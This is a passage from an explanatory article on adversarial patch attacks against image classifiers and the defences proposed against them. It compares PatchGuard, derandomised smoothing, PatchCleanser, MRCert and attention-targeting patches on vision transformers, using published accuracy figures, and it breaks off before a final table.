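An attacker who knows about the mask could try lower scores, to keep them from being the strongest. This creates the dilemma on which the proof rests. Let $t$ be the target's total outside the patch's window, $e$ the total the patch creates inside it, and $e'$ the total in the window that the defence removes. The target ends up with

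$$t+e-e' \le t$$

because the defence removes the window with the highest total, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$. High scores disappear with the window. Lower scores may survive, but then the defence has removed at least as much of the target's evidence somewhere else. In the example, no patch at those two positions can leave the target with more than 4.

In the worst case for the true class, the patch sets that class's scores to zero in one window, and the defence then removes its strongest remaining window. To certify an image, Xiang and colleagues check for every possible patch position whether the true class's remaining score exceeds every other class's limit $t$. They can do this from the clean image, without generating any attacks.

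The proof is stronger if it uses the fact that the affected positions are neighbours. An earlier defence, De-randomized Smoothing, classifies narrow bands of the image separately and takes a majority vote. Its proof requires a lead of more than twice the number of votes a patch can change. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven votes in a row, where every third vote is wrong, so eight are right and three are wrong. If a patch can change three votes, the lead of five is too small for the proof. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the patch can change only two right votes, and the right answer still wins by six to five.

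### How much PatchGuard can prove

The table shows results on ImageNet. Patch sizes are shares of the image area, and clean accuracies are for the 2% setting.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

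PatchGuard's certified accuracy against a 2% patch is more than three times that of clipped BagNet, but robust masking accounts for only part of the difference. Xiang and colleagues also trained their BagNet with the region of strongest evidence for the true class masked out, so it learned to use the rest of the image. Without this training, certified accuracy was 13.3% instead of 26.0%, while clean accuracy was almost the same. Clipped BagNet had ordinary training, so it is probably fairer to judge the masking itself by comparing 13.3% with clipped BagNet's 7.1%.

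The same defence certified 86.7% of ImageNette images against a 2% patch and had a clean accuracy of 95.0%. ImageNette's ten very different classes are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, many of which resemble each other. When Xiang and colleagues required only that the true class stay among the top five on ImageNet, certified accuracy against the 2% patch doubled to 52.9%.

Robust masking relies on the network not needing any one part of the image. On ImageNette, BagNet-17 had an accuracy of 95.9%, and removing a 6×6 window of its scores lowered this to an average of 95.8% across all window positions. But a proof has to hold for the worst window. For 7.3% of the images, removing at least one of the windows led to a wrong answer, compared with 4.1% that were wrong with nothing removed. On CIFAR-10, the share rose from 14.6% to 27.0%, which helps explain why the defence did worse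 there.

The defence removes a window for every class even when the image has no patch. Xiang and colleagues tried removing a window only if it held more than a set share of the evidence. With masking switched off, clean accuracy on ImageNette rose by half a percentage point, but certified accuracy fell from 86.7% to zero.

Overestimating the patch size slightly reduces the share of images the defence can certify. With a window meant for patches of 4.5%, it certified 86.0% of ImageNette images against a patch of 1%, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size. But if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies.

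### Feature Norm Clipping

Yu and colleagues put their cap on the feature vectors and keep the ordinary network with its wide receptive fields. Their method, Feature Norm Clipping, is the defence mentioned earlier that shortens unusually long feature vectors. It replaces the vector $f_{ij}$ at each position with

$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\;\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}\|f\|\big)$$

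where the mean covers all positions of the same feature map and α is a setting between 1.0 and 1.2 in the reported results. A vector longer than α times the average keeps its direction but shrinks to that length. If the average is 2 and α is 1.1, for example, the limit is 2.2 and the vector (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (1.32, 1.76).

Because the limit depends on the average norm, a patch raises its own limit somewhat. Suppose 48 vectors have a norm of 2 and the patch produces one with a norm of 100. The average is 4, so with α = 1 the patch's vector is limited to twice the length of the others instead of 50 times as long. But if the patch could produce a norm of 1,000, the limit would rise to about 22.

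Clipping only once, at the end, would therefore leave the network vulnerable to a very strong patch. Yu and colleagues clip after each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, which restricts the peak before the next block can enlarge it. Accuracy under attack fell when they used too few clipping layers or set α too high.

Clipping leaves the network's weights unchanged. The network only needs a little extra time on the training data to update the averages in its normalisation layers, and clipping adds about 5% to ResNet-50's computation. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with α = 1.1 against universal patches, which Yu and colleagues made for each defended network using Brown's method.

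| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, with clipping | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.6% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 49.5% |

The results don't depend much on the target class. With α = 1.0 and *LaVAN* patches covering 5% of the image, ResNet-50's accuracy was 58.3% when the target was a toaster, and between 55.7% and 63.3% for three other targets. Patches made for single images were somewhat more effective.

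These are large gains for a small change, but they come without a proof. Yu and colleagues used adaptive attacks, optimising the patches on the network with clipping in place. However, clipping also shrinks the gradients that guide this optimisation. They reasonably treat the smaller gradients as a sign that the patch has less influence, but small gradients can also make a harmful patch harder to find without making it less harmful. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that several defences against faint perturbations had looked strong for a similar reason. An attack that doesn't need gradients, or one that spreads its effect over many positions, would be a useful check on the 59.6%.

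That figure also can't be compared directly with PatchGuard's 26.0%, because the first is accuracy under particular attacks and the second is a guaranteed minimum against any attack within the assumptions. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods under the same attacks by adding robust masking with a 4×4 window to an ordinary ResNet-50. The masked network's accuracy was 67.0% on clean images and 33.8% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about equally well. The comparison tested masking without the narrow receptive fields PatchGuard was designed for, and a 4×4 window removes almost a third of a 7×7 grid.

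### What narrow receptive fields cost

PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 54.6%, more than 21 points below ResNet-50's. Robust masking causes little of this loss, since the BagNet had only 56.5% without the defence. Most of the loss comes from the narrow receptive fields, which keep a BagNet from relating distant parts of an object to each other.

Xiang and colleagues measured this drawback by comparing the three BagNets. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a patch covering 6.2% of the image. They enlarged the images to 192×192 pixels, so the patch is 48 pixels wide. The second column follows from the reach formula.

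| Width of receptive field | Positions the patch can affect | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 10×10 | 87.9% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 8×8 | 83.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 7×7 | 75.0% | 37.5% |

The narrowest field gives the worst clean accuracy and the best certified accuracy, which supports the view that a patch's reach matters, at least for what can be proved. But a narrower field isn't always better. On ImageNette, against a 2% patch, certified accuracy was 86.0%, 86.7% and 82.8% for the same three widths. A network can't be certified on images it already gets wrong without a patch, so at some point the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in protection.

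Other certified defences of the time had similar drawbacks. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022) cites a top-performing method that cut ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 30% and took about a hundred times as long per image, while certifying 13.9% of images.

### How PatchCURE recovers some of the loss

Part of the loss was due to older training methods. With a newer training recipe, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) got 67.3% from an undefended BagNet-17 and 80.1% from ResNet-50 in *PatchCURE*. That gap is about 13 points, compared with almost 20 in the PatchGuard experiments.

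PatchCURE recovers more accuracy by using narrow receptive fields in only the early layers of the network. A patch can therefore affect only a limited part of the feature map these layers produce. PatchCURE then masks different parts of this map and runs the remaining layers, which have wide fields, on each masked version. At least one mask is certain to cover everything the patch has affected, and a set of rules combines the answers. The early layers run only once per image, while the later ones run many times, so switching to wide fields earlier gives the network more long-range information but makes it slower.

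PatchCURE works with BagNets, but its best results come from a vision transformer. An ordinary transformer lets every image token exchange information with every other, so a patch on one token can affect them all. PatchCURE's narrow layers let tokens exchange information only within a group. One version divides the image into seven full-height vertical strips, each 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most two strips, so at least five are untouched. Unlike a small square, each strip still combines information across the image's full height.

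The table compares several versions on ImageNet, with certified accuracy for one 2% patch anywhere on the image.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| PatchCURE, strips in all 12 layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
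| PatchCURE, strips in the first 6 layers | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, wide fields in all layers | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

With strips in all 12 layers, the transformer is almost as fast as the undefended one and loses only about 5 points of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is only 44.2%, so there is no proof for more than half of the images. The defence in the last row recovers nearly all the clean accuracy and certifies many more images, but takes almost 100 times as long as the undefended network. It has no narrow layers left, so it is a different kind of defence that works by covering parts of the input.

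The BagNet row is the most useful for judging PatchGuard because it uses the same kind of network, with 17-pixel receptive fields. Certified accuracy still rose from 26.0% to 44.1%, so narrow receptive fields were not the only thing limiting PatchGuard's certified accuracy. Both the training and the masking procedure had changed, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

In the *PatchCURE* tests, certified accuracy fell fastest as patches grew in the version with strips in all layers. Dividing the image into 32×32-pixel squares instead made the defence less sensitive to patch size, because a 32-pixel patch can touch at most four of the 49 squares. But clean accuracy was 71.3%, seven points lower than with strips. The masks still depend on an estimate of the patch's size and shape.

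A defence can certify more images if raising an alarm under attack is enough. Xiang and colleagues also tested a version of PatchCURE that gives an answer only when the predictions for all the masked versions agree, and otherwise raises an alarm. With strips in all layers, the defence could guarantee either the right answer or an alarm under attack for 64.7% of images, compared with 44.2% for the right answer alone. However, clean accuracy also fell to 64.7%, because the network raised false alarms on unpatched images.

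### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly builds on these designs. *MRCert* (2026) still uses PatchCURE as a state-of-the-art defence for comparison, and its base model is PatchCURE's transformer with narrow receptive fields. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to networks that can give an image several labels. It asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class, so in theory any certified defence for single labels can protect each answer. Such a network could report both a banana and a toaster in Brown's photograph, and a proof for the "banana" question would mean that the sticker couldn't remove that label.

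Training also remains important. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the input image, to German traffic signs. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 4.8% of images for a ResNet-50 against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, because the network misclassified partly covered signs. After training on masked images, it certified 60.0%. The researchers tested 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network only once, but a gain of 55 points is far too large to come from the choice of images. Xiang and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale in 2020, when training with masked evidence doubled PatchGuard's certified accuracy on ImageNet.

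## What if parts of the image are covered before the network looks?

An adversarial patch has no effect once it is covered, and even an ordinary network with wide receptive fields can then classify the image. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so early defences tried to find it. Later ones cover many places in turn and compare the network's predictions, which makes it possible to prove that an attack will fail.

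### Guessing where the patch is

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated a patch like a watermark that software has to find and remove. The defence starts with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the network's answer. The influential pixels clustered densely around the patch in patched images and were more scattered in ordinary photographs. The defence blacks out large clusters, and the network then classifies the image again.

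Hayes tested this on VGG-19 with 400 ImageNet photographs. Against targeted *LaVAN* patches, the defence succeeded on 98.0% of the attacked images when the patch covered 2% of the image, 67.2% at 10%, and 15.3% at 25%. A second version was given the patch's location and filled the area with colours from its surroundings. It succeeded on 88.0% of images at 10% and 68.5% at 25%, so the first version seems to have failed on large patches in large part because it could not find them. The search also lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%, because it sometimes blacked out part of the real object.

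Karmon and colleagues' gradient maps rarely located the patch, but they showed which pixels would have to change to correct the network's answer. Hayes's maps discard negative signals and show mainly what supports the current answer. The two tests also used different networks.

Hayes then attacked the defence by changing the same number of pixels but scattering them instead of clustering them. The defence succeeded on 29.9% of images when the attacker could spread the pixels over a quarter of the image, and on 4.6% when the pixels could be anywhere. Scattered pixels aren't a patch in the usual sense, so this test alone doesn't show that a compact patch could get past the defence.

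*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) introduced the contrast-smoothing defence mentioned earlier, tested it against an attack that replaces any step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, and called it by far the most resistant of the defences compared. Stronger attacks soon followed. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite one that cut the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 14%, and the adaptive patches by Yu and colleagues left ResNet-50 with about 1%. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* lists both this defence and Hayes's as broken by adaptive attacks. Both defences rely on detecting a particular sign of a patch, and an attacker who knows the sign can avoid producing it.

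### A vote among narrow strips

In derandomised smoothing, the strip-voting method by Levine and Feizi mentioned in the previous section, the network classifies one narrow strip of the image at a time, with the rest left blank. Each classification counts as one vote, so a patch can change only the votes of strips it touches.

Earlier smoothing methods kept randomly chosen single pixels, which are more likely to overlap a patch than a block with the same number of pixels. Levine and Feizi give the example of an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch. If the network receives four randomly chosen pixels, at least one lies in the patch 46% of the time, whereas a 2×2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of the time.

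With a patch $m$ pixels wide and strips $s$ pixels wide, starting at every column of the image, the patch touches $m+s-1$ strips. At worst, each of these votes moves from the true class $c$ to a rival $c'$, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

$$n_c - n_{c'} > 2(m+s-1)$$

for every rival, where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$ in the clean image.

For example, a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and gives 32 votes, because strips that reach the right edge continue at the left. A 5-pixel patch touches eight strips of width 4, so the true class needs a lead of more than 16. If "ship" has 25 votes and "truck" has 7, the worst attack leaves ship ahead 17 to 15. If the votes are 23 to 9, the attack could put ship behind 15 to 17, so there is no proof that the prediction would hold.

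The method is called "derandomised" because it uses every possible strip. Random methods estimate the vote from a sample, often 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, and must allow for error. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, using all the strips raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

The network may also abstain on a strip that contains too little evidence. On handwritten digits, where many strips are completely black, a threshold that allowed abstaining raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. The threshold made little difference on CIFAR-10, where nearly every strip shows something.

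In the final CIFAR-10 test, the method certified 57.6% of images against a 5×5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was about 14%. Levine and Feizi used 25-pixel strips and 42-pixel patches there, so the true class had to lead by more than 132 votes, even though a strip that narrow often shows very little of the object.

Vision transformers work better on mostly blank images. For 32-pixel patches (2% of the image), *MRCert* lists a certified accuracy of 38.3% for the smoothed vision transformers and 41.4% for a later method of the same kind. But their clean accuracies are only 69.3% and 70.8%, because each vote still comes from a small part of the image.

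### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

An object is easier to recognise when only a small part of the image is missing, so *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers one small area at a time. The method works with any image classifier.

Consider a toy image that is a single row of nine squares. A patch can cover up to two neighbouring squares. Four masks, each three squares wide, are enough to cover every possible patch:

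```
square   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
mask A   # # # . . . . . .
mask B   . . # # # . . . .
mask C   . . . . # # # . .
mask D   . . . . . . # # #
patch    . . . P P . . . .
```

In the first round, the defence applies each mask in turn, and the network classifies the four views. If the image shows a banana and has no patch, all four answers will usually be "banana". When they are, the defence returns this answer and stops.

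Suppose a patch covers squares 4 and 5. Mask B hides all of it, mask C hides half, and masks A and D miss it. The network might answer "toaster" with A, "banana" with B, "lemon" with C and "toaster" with D. Choosing the most common answer would give the attacker's answer, "toaster". Choosing the answer that differs from it wouldn't work either, because both "banana" and "lemon" do.

The second round tests each dissenting answer. The defence keeps the mask that produced it and adds each of the four masks again:

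| First mask and its answer | A added | B added | C added | D added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, "banana" | banana | banana | banana | banana | Accept |
| C, "lemon" | toaster | banana | lemon | lemon | Reject |

Mask B already covers the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of the scene. Mask C leaves part of the patch visible, and the answer changes when mask B is added. The defence accepts a dissenting answer only if all four second-round answers agree with it, so here it returns "banana".

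If no dissenting answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer from the first round. This helps with clean images, where one mask may hide an important part of an object and produce a wrong answer. That answer often changes when another mask is added, so it fails the test.

### Why every pair of masks matters

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the right answer if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may be the same mask used twice, so the toy image has ten different views to check, four with one mask and six with two.

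The proof relies on the fact that a patched image and a clean image look exactly the same once a mask covers the patch. The attacker then has three ways to get a wrong answer, and each one fails:

- All the first-round answers could agree on the wrong label. But one mask covers the patch, and the network classifies that view correctly.
- A wrong dissenting answer could pass the second round. But one of the added masks covers the patch, and the network then gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
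- The defence could fall back on a wrong majority. But then the right answer from the view without the patch would be a dissenting one. Every second-round view based on it is also free of the patch, so it would already have passed.

None of these steps depends on how the attacker designed the patch. A labelled test image is certified if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it makes even one mistake, there is no proof for that image.

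### How much it certifies, and how slowly

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists results for this vision transformer, a ResNet, and ResMLP, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
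|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The clean accuracies with PatchCleanser, given for the 2% setting, are less than one point below those of the undefended networks. The ResNet row shows that a proof is possible even with wide receptive fields. The ResNet's 53.0% for a 2% patch is also higher than the BagNets' 26.0% in PatchGuard and 44.1% in PatchCURE.

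The drawback is the number of times the network has to run. A 24-pixel mask has about 40,000 possible positions on a 224×224 image, far too many to try. The defence therefore moves the mask in steps of $s$ pixels and enlarges it to close the gaps. To cover any patch of width $p$, the mask must have a width of at least

$$m = p+s-1$$

Covering a 32-pixel patch with six mask positions in each direction takes 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and hiding about 8% of the image. Three positions in each direction take only nine masks, but each is 96 pixels wide and hides 18%. Running the network fewer times therefore requires it to recognise objects with more of the image hidden.

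With 36 masks, a clean image needs 36 runs if the network makes the same prediction for every masked view. Each view with a different prediction can add as many as 36 more runs, and certifying an image means checking 666 views. *MRCert* reports that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours, or just under three seconds per image. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant whose number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of masks, but it has lower clean accuracy.

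Later work has mostly improved the speed of double masking or the training of the classifier. In PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues sped up double masking by applying it to an internal feature map. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) focuses on training the classifier for PatchCleanser. MSGreedyCutout, the strongest earlier transformer method that Lyu and colleagues cite, had a certified accuracy of 64.9% against a 2% patch and a clean accuracy of 82.4%. In May 2025, *PatchDEMUX* still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label.

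### An alarm needs only one round

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the right answer. The defence only has to compare the network's answer for the whole image with its answers for the masked views, and raise an alarm if any masked view gives a different answer. In the toy example, the whole image gives "toaster" and mask B gives "banana", so the alarm goes off.

The proof is also shorter, because it doesn't need pairs of masks. If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every single mask, a patch that causes a wrong answer must trigger the alarm, because the view in which a mask covers the patch still gets the right label. The proof fails if any mask leads to a wrong answer on the clean image. Suppose mask B hides so much of the banana that the network answers "lemon". An attacker could put a patch under mask B that makes the network answer "lemon" on every other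 view too. All the views would then agree, so there would be no alarm.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with HiCert, a method that also checks the network's confidence. Suppose the network gives "lemon" a confidence of only 0.3 under mask B. The attacker can't raise this number, because mask B covers the patch. HiCert raises an alarm when any masked view has low confidence, so it catches the attack even though all the labels agree.

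For a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert narrowed the gap between clean accuracy and certified detection to 0.1 percentage points, from 9.1 for the best earlier method. This can't be compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because an alarm doesn't provide the right answer. The detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a detector that raised an alarm for every image would be certified on all of them. Checking confidence makes alarms on clean images more likely, which they accept for the sake of safety in critical systems.

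### Has one round caught up with two?

Lyu and colleagues claim that CertMask can recover the right answer with a single round of masks. They arrange the masks so that at least $k$ of them cover each possible patch. If the masked images receive different labels and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, they report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 62.1% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser.

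Their theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that this rule picks the right label. In the toy example, $k$ is 1, and both "banana" and "lemon" appear exactly once. With a larger $k$, a patch might make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times. It might also produce "banana" in one extra view, so that the label appears $k+1$ times and the majority decides instead. Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser has a second round for this reason.

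The reported results also raise doubts, because certified accuracy for a 3% patch fell from 78.6% when one mask covered each possible patch to 74.0% when six did, although extra coverage was supposed to strengthen the guarantee. The drop would make sense if the test only checks for the right answer under each single mask, since more masks give the network more chances to make a mistake. That condition is enough to guarantee an alarm but not to recover the answer. Detection methods before HiCert certified about three quarters of ImageNet images, which is close to CertMask's 75.5%.

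One round of masking isn't necessarily faster either. With the settings Lyu and colleagues used for a 2% patch, their formula gives 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser with a 6×6 grid would need only 666 views to try every pair of masks. Until someone proves that CertMask's rule returns the right label, the best-supported figures for recovery against a 2% patch are still the ones between 62% and 65%.

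### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's proof needs the true label, which isn't available when a camera is in use, and some of the camera's images may already contain a patch. One could instead check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer as the whole image. But if the clean image was certified, a patched version that changes the network's answer always fails this check. In the toy example, the whole image gives "toaster" and mask B gives "banana". PatchCleanser can still return "banana", but it can't confirm that this answer is guaranteed.

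*MRCert* (2026) tries to provide that guarantee. Suppose a defence would return the same answer for every image that differs from the received one only within a patch-sized area. The original scene is one of those images, because it differs from the received image only where the patch is, so the defence would return the same answer for it. The certificate therefore guarantees that the answer is the one the defence would have given without the patch, though that answer may still be wrong.

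To certify an image that already contains a patch, MRCert looks for one mask under which the network's answer stays the same whichever three further masks are added. It needs the extra masks because the proof must cover a second patch as well. The network therefore has to recognise the object with up to four areas covered. The table gives results for clean ImageNet images with the same vision transformer.

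| Patch width | PatchCURE, clean | PatchCURE, certified | MRCert, clean | MRCert, certified | MRCert, also certified with any one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels (0.5% of the image) | 81.6% | 63.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels (2% of the image) | 81.4% | 53.4% | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The last column counts images for which both the clean version and every patched version would receive a correct answer with a certificate. PatchCURE can't provide this guarantee. In a test with real attacks on 500 images, MRCert certified the right answer for 35.1% of the images that the undefended network misclassified because of 16-pixel patches, and for 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none.

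On the images with 32-pixel patches, however, PatchCURE gave the right answer 62.2% of the time and MRCert only 49.0%. MRCert's advantage is that it identifies which of its answers are guaranteed. This is useful if a person can review the remaining images, but less so if the system has to act on every answer.

### When the patch isn't in one piece

All these guarantees assume that one mask can cover all the false evidence. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) violates this assumption by spreading the altered pixels over many parts of the image. Spreading them isn't enough in itself, since an older attack with several separate stickers failed against PatchCleanser because the masks damaged its pattern.

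He and his colleagues therefore hid random parts of the image while they optimised the pattern, so that it would still work with pieces missing. Suppose the toy image has altered squares at positions 2, 5 and 8. Each mask covers at most one of them, so two masks always leave at least one visible. If any one square is enough to produce "toaster", every view in both rounds gives "toaster". PatchCleanser then returns the wrong answer, and its check on the received image labels that answer as certified.

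This doesn't contradict the proof, which never applied to such a pattern. But a user who receives the certificate can't tell whether the assumption holds. He and colleagues argue that larger masks can't solve the problem, because a mask big enough to cover a widespread pattern would also hide the object.

DorPatch is also quite different from the sticker on Brown's table. The digital version is almost invisible and resembles an attack that changes every pixel slightly, which patch defences were not designed to stop. But He and colleagues also report success in physical tests, so a physical attack may not need a single compact patch.

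A defender can allow for more than one patch, but the number of views grows quickly. *MRCert* explains that recovering from two patches with double masking's approach takes up to four masks at a time. With 36 masks to choose from, that raises the number of views from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two. The network also has to recognise the image from the parts left uncovered. In the tests for *MRCert*, neither PatchCURE nor a recent smoothing method could certify any 224×224 image against two patches, each 48 pixels wide.

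## Do attention layers or an eye-like gaze help?

ResNet-50 gives all 49 positions of its last grid the same weight in the final average. Two other designs are more selective. Vision transformers use attention layers to weigh the parts of an image, and foveated networks imitate the sharp centre and coarse surroundings of human sight. However, very small patches have often fooled vision transformers more easily than comparable CNNs, and the best-known studies of foveated networks tested faint perturbations rather than patches.

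### From image tokens to attention weights

A vision transformer divides the image into squares called image tokens. With the common size of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image gives 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector and adds information about its position. It also adds an extra vector, called the class token, which gathers evidence from the whole image. The final layer computes the logits from the class token.

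In a self-attention layer, every token receives information from all the others. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For a token with query $q$, it then computes

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The match score $s_j$ is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

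Suppose the class token compares its query with three image tokens, which show a banana, a table and an empty corner. An attacker puts a patch in the corner, which raises that token's score from 0 to 8.

| Token | Score, no patch | Weight, no patch | Score, with patch | Weight, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 66.5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Table | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Corner | 0 | 9.0% | 8 | 99.7% |

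Suppose also that the banana token's value contains 4 points of evidence for "banana", the table token's contains 1, and the patch's contains 4 points for "toaster". Plain averaging would give "banana" 1.67 and "toaster" 1.33, so "banana" would win. With the attention weights, "toaster" gets 3.99 and "banana" 0.01. "Toaster" wins even though the patch's value isn't unusually large, because the patch gets nearly all the attention weight, leaving little for the other tokens.

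Because softmax exponentiates attention scores, one image token can get almost all the weight. If the other 195 tokens have equal scores, it needs a score only about 9.9 points higher than theirs to get 99%.

This "attention" is a learned weighting. Every token enters the network at full resolution and the layer processes them all at once, so there is no eye movement or loss of acuity.

### More robust to damage, less robust to patches

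Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared CNNs with DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. They trained both with the same settings because they found that two normalisation techniques alone could change a ResNet's vulnerability considerably. Their ResNet-50 and DeiT-small were similar in size and had accuracies of 78.8% and 79.9% on unaltered images.

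In one test, they damaged randomly chosen tokens with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. In another, they optimised patches that each covered one token. The table shows how often each network misclassified images that both had originally classified correctly.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 32 tokens (16% of the image) | 3.7% | 1.8% |
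| Natural corruption of 96 tokens (49%) | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 tokens | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| One adversarial patch (0.5%) | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Two adversarial patches (1%) | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Four adversarial patches (2%) | 87.2% | 100% |

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. When natural corruption covered part of the object, DeiT gave the damaged tokens less weight, whereas ResNet treated them like any others. DeiT instead gave more attention to an optimised patch.

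Their gradient maps only partly support this. The pixel with the strongest influence on the wrong answer lay inside the patch in 9.6% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet-50. The difference is large, but even for DeiT-small, the strongest pixel was outside the patch in about nine out of ten cases.

Comparing other architectures gives better evidence. MLP-Mixer divides the image into the same kind of tokens but has no attention, and one patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. The Swin Transformer, which also did about as well as the CNNs, has attention only within local windows that shift from layer to layer, so a single token can't immediately attract attention from the whole image. This advantage seems to disappear with larger patches, since Dutta and Zhang's 14% patches fooled Swin on more than 99% of images.

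The result for natural corruption is also less certain than it appears in the table. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch*, Guo (2023) suspects that self-attention itself makes transformers overly sensitive to damaged tokens. Guo reports that the accuracy of even the most robust transformers fell by more than 15% on corrupted images, such as those with added noise. Gu and colleagues averaged their results across 15 kinds of corruption, which could hide a weakness to one of them. The two studies also used different networks.

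### Patches designed to attract attention

Ordinary attacks may underestimate how vulnerable attention is. An attacker improves a patch by following the gradient, but a slight change in a score barely changes its softmax weight when that weight is close to 0 or 1. The slope is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the weight, so it is 0.25 for a weight of 50% but only about 0.001 for a weight of 0.1%. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore mostly changes the patch's values and does little to change its weight.

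To correct this, they added the match scores themselves, before softmax, to what the attacker maximises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i}}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of the token under the patch and $q_j$ are the queries of all $n$ tokens. The attack combines this quantity over all heads and layers. A second version uses only the class token's query.

One key can attract many queries at once because, in trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving the patch's key towards the query cluster then raises its attention score for nearly all queries. If the two clusters overlapped, moving the key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

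Lovisotto and colleagues made a 16×16-pixel patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and placed it to cover exactly one token, either in the top left corner or in the centre. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same basic architecture but different training. The table shows the remaining accuracy. The attention objective is the version for the class token.

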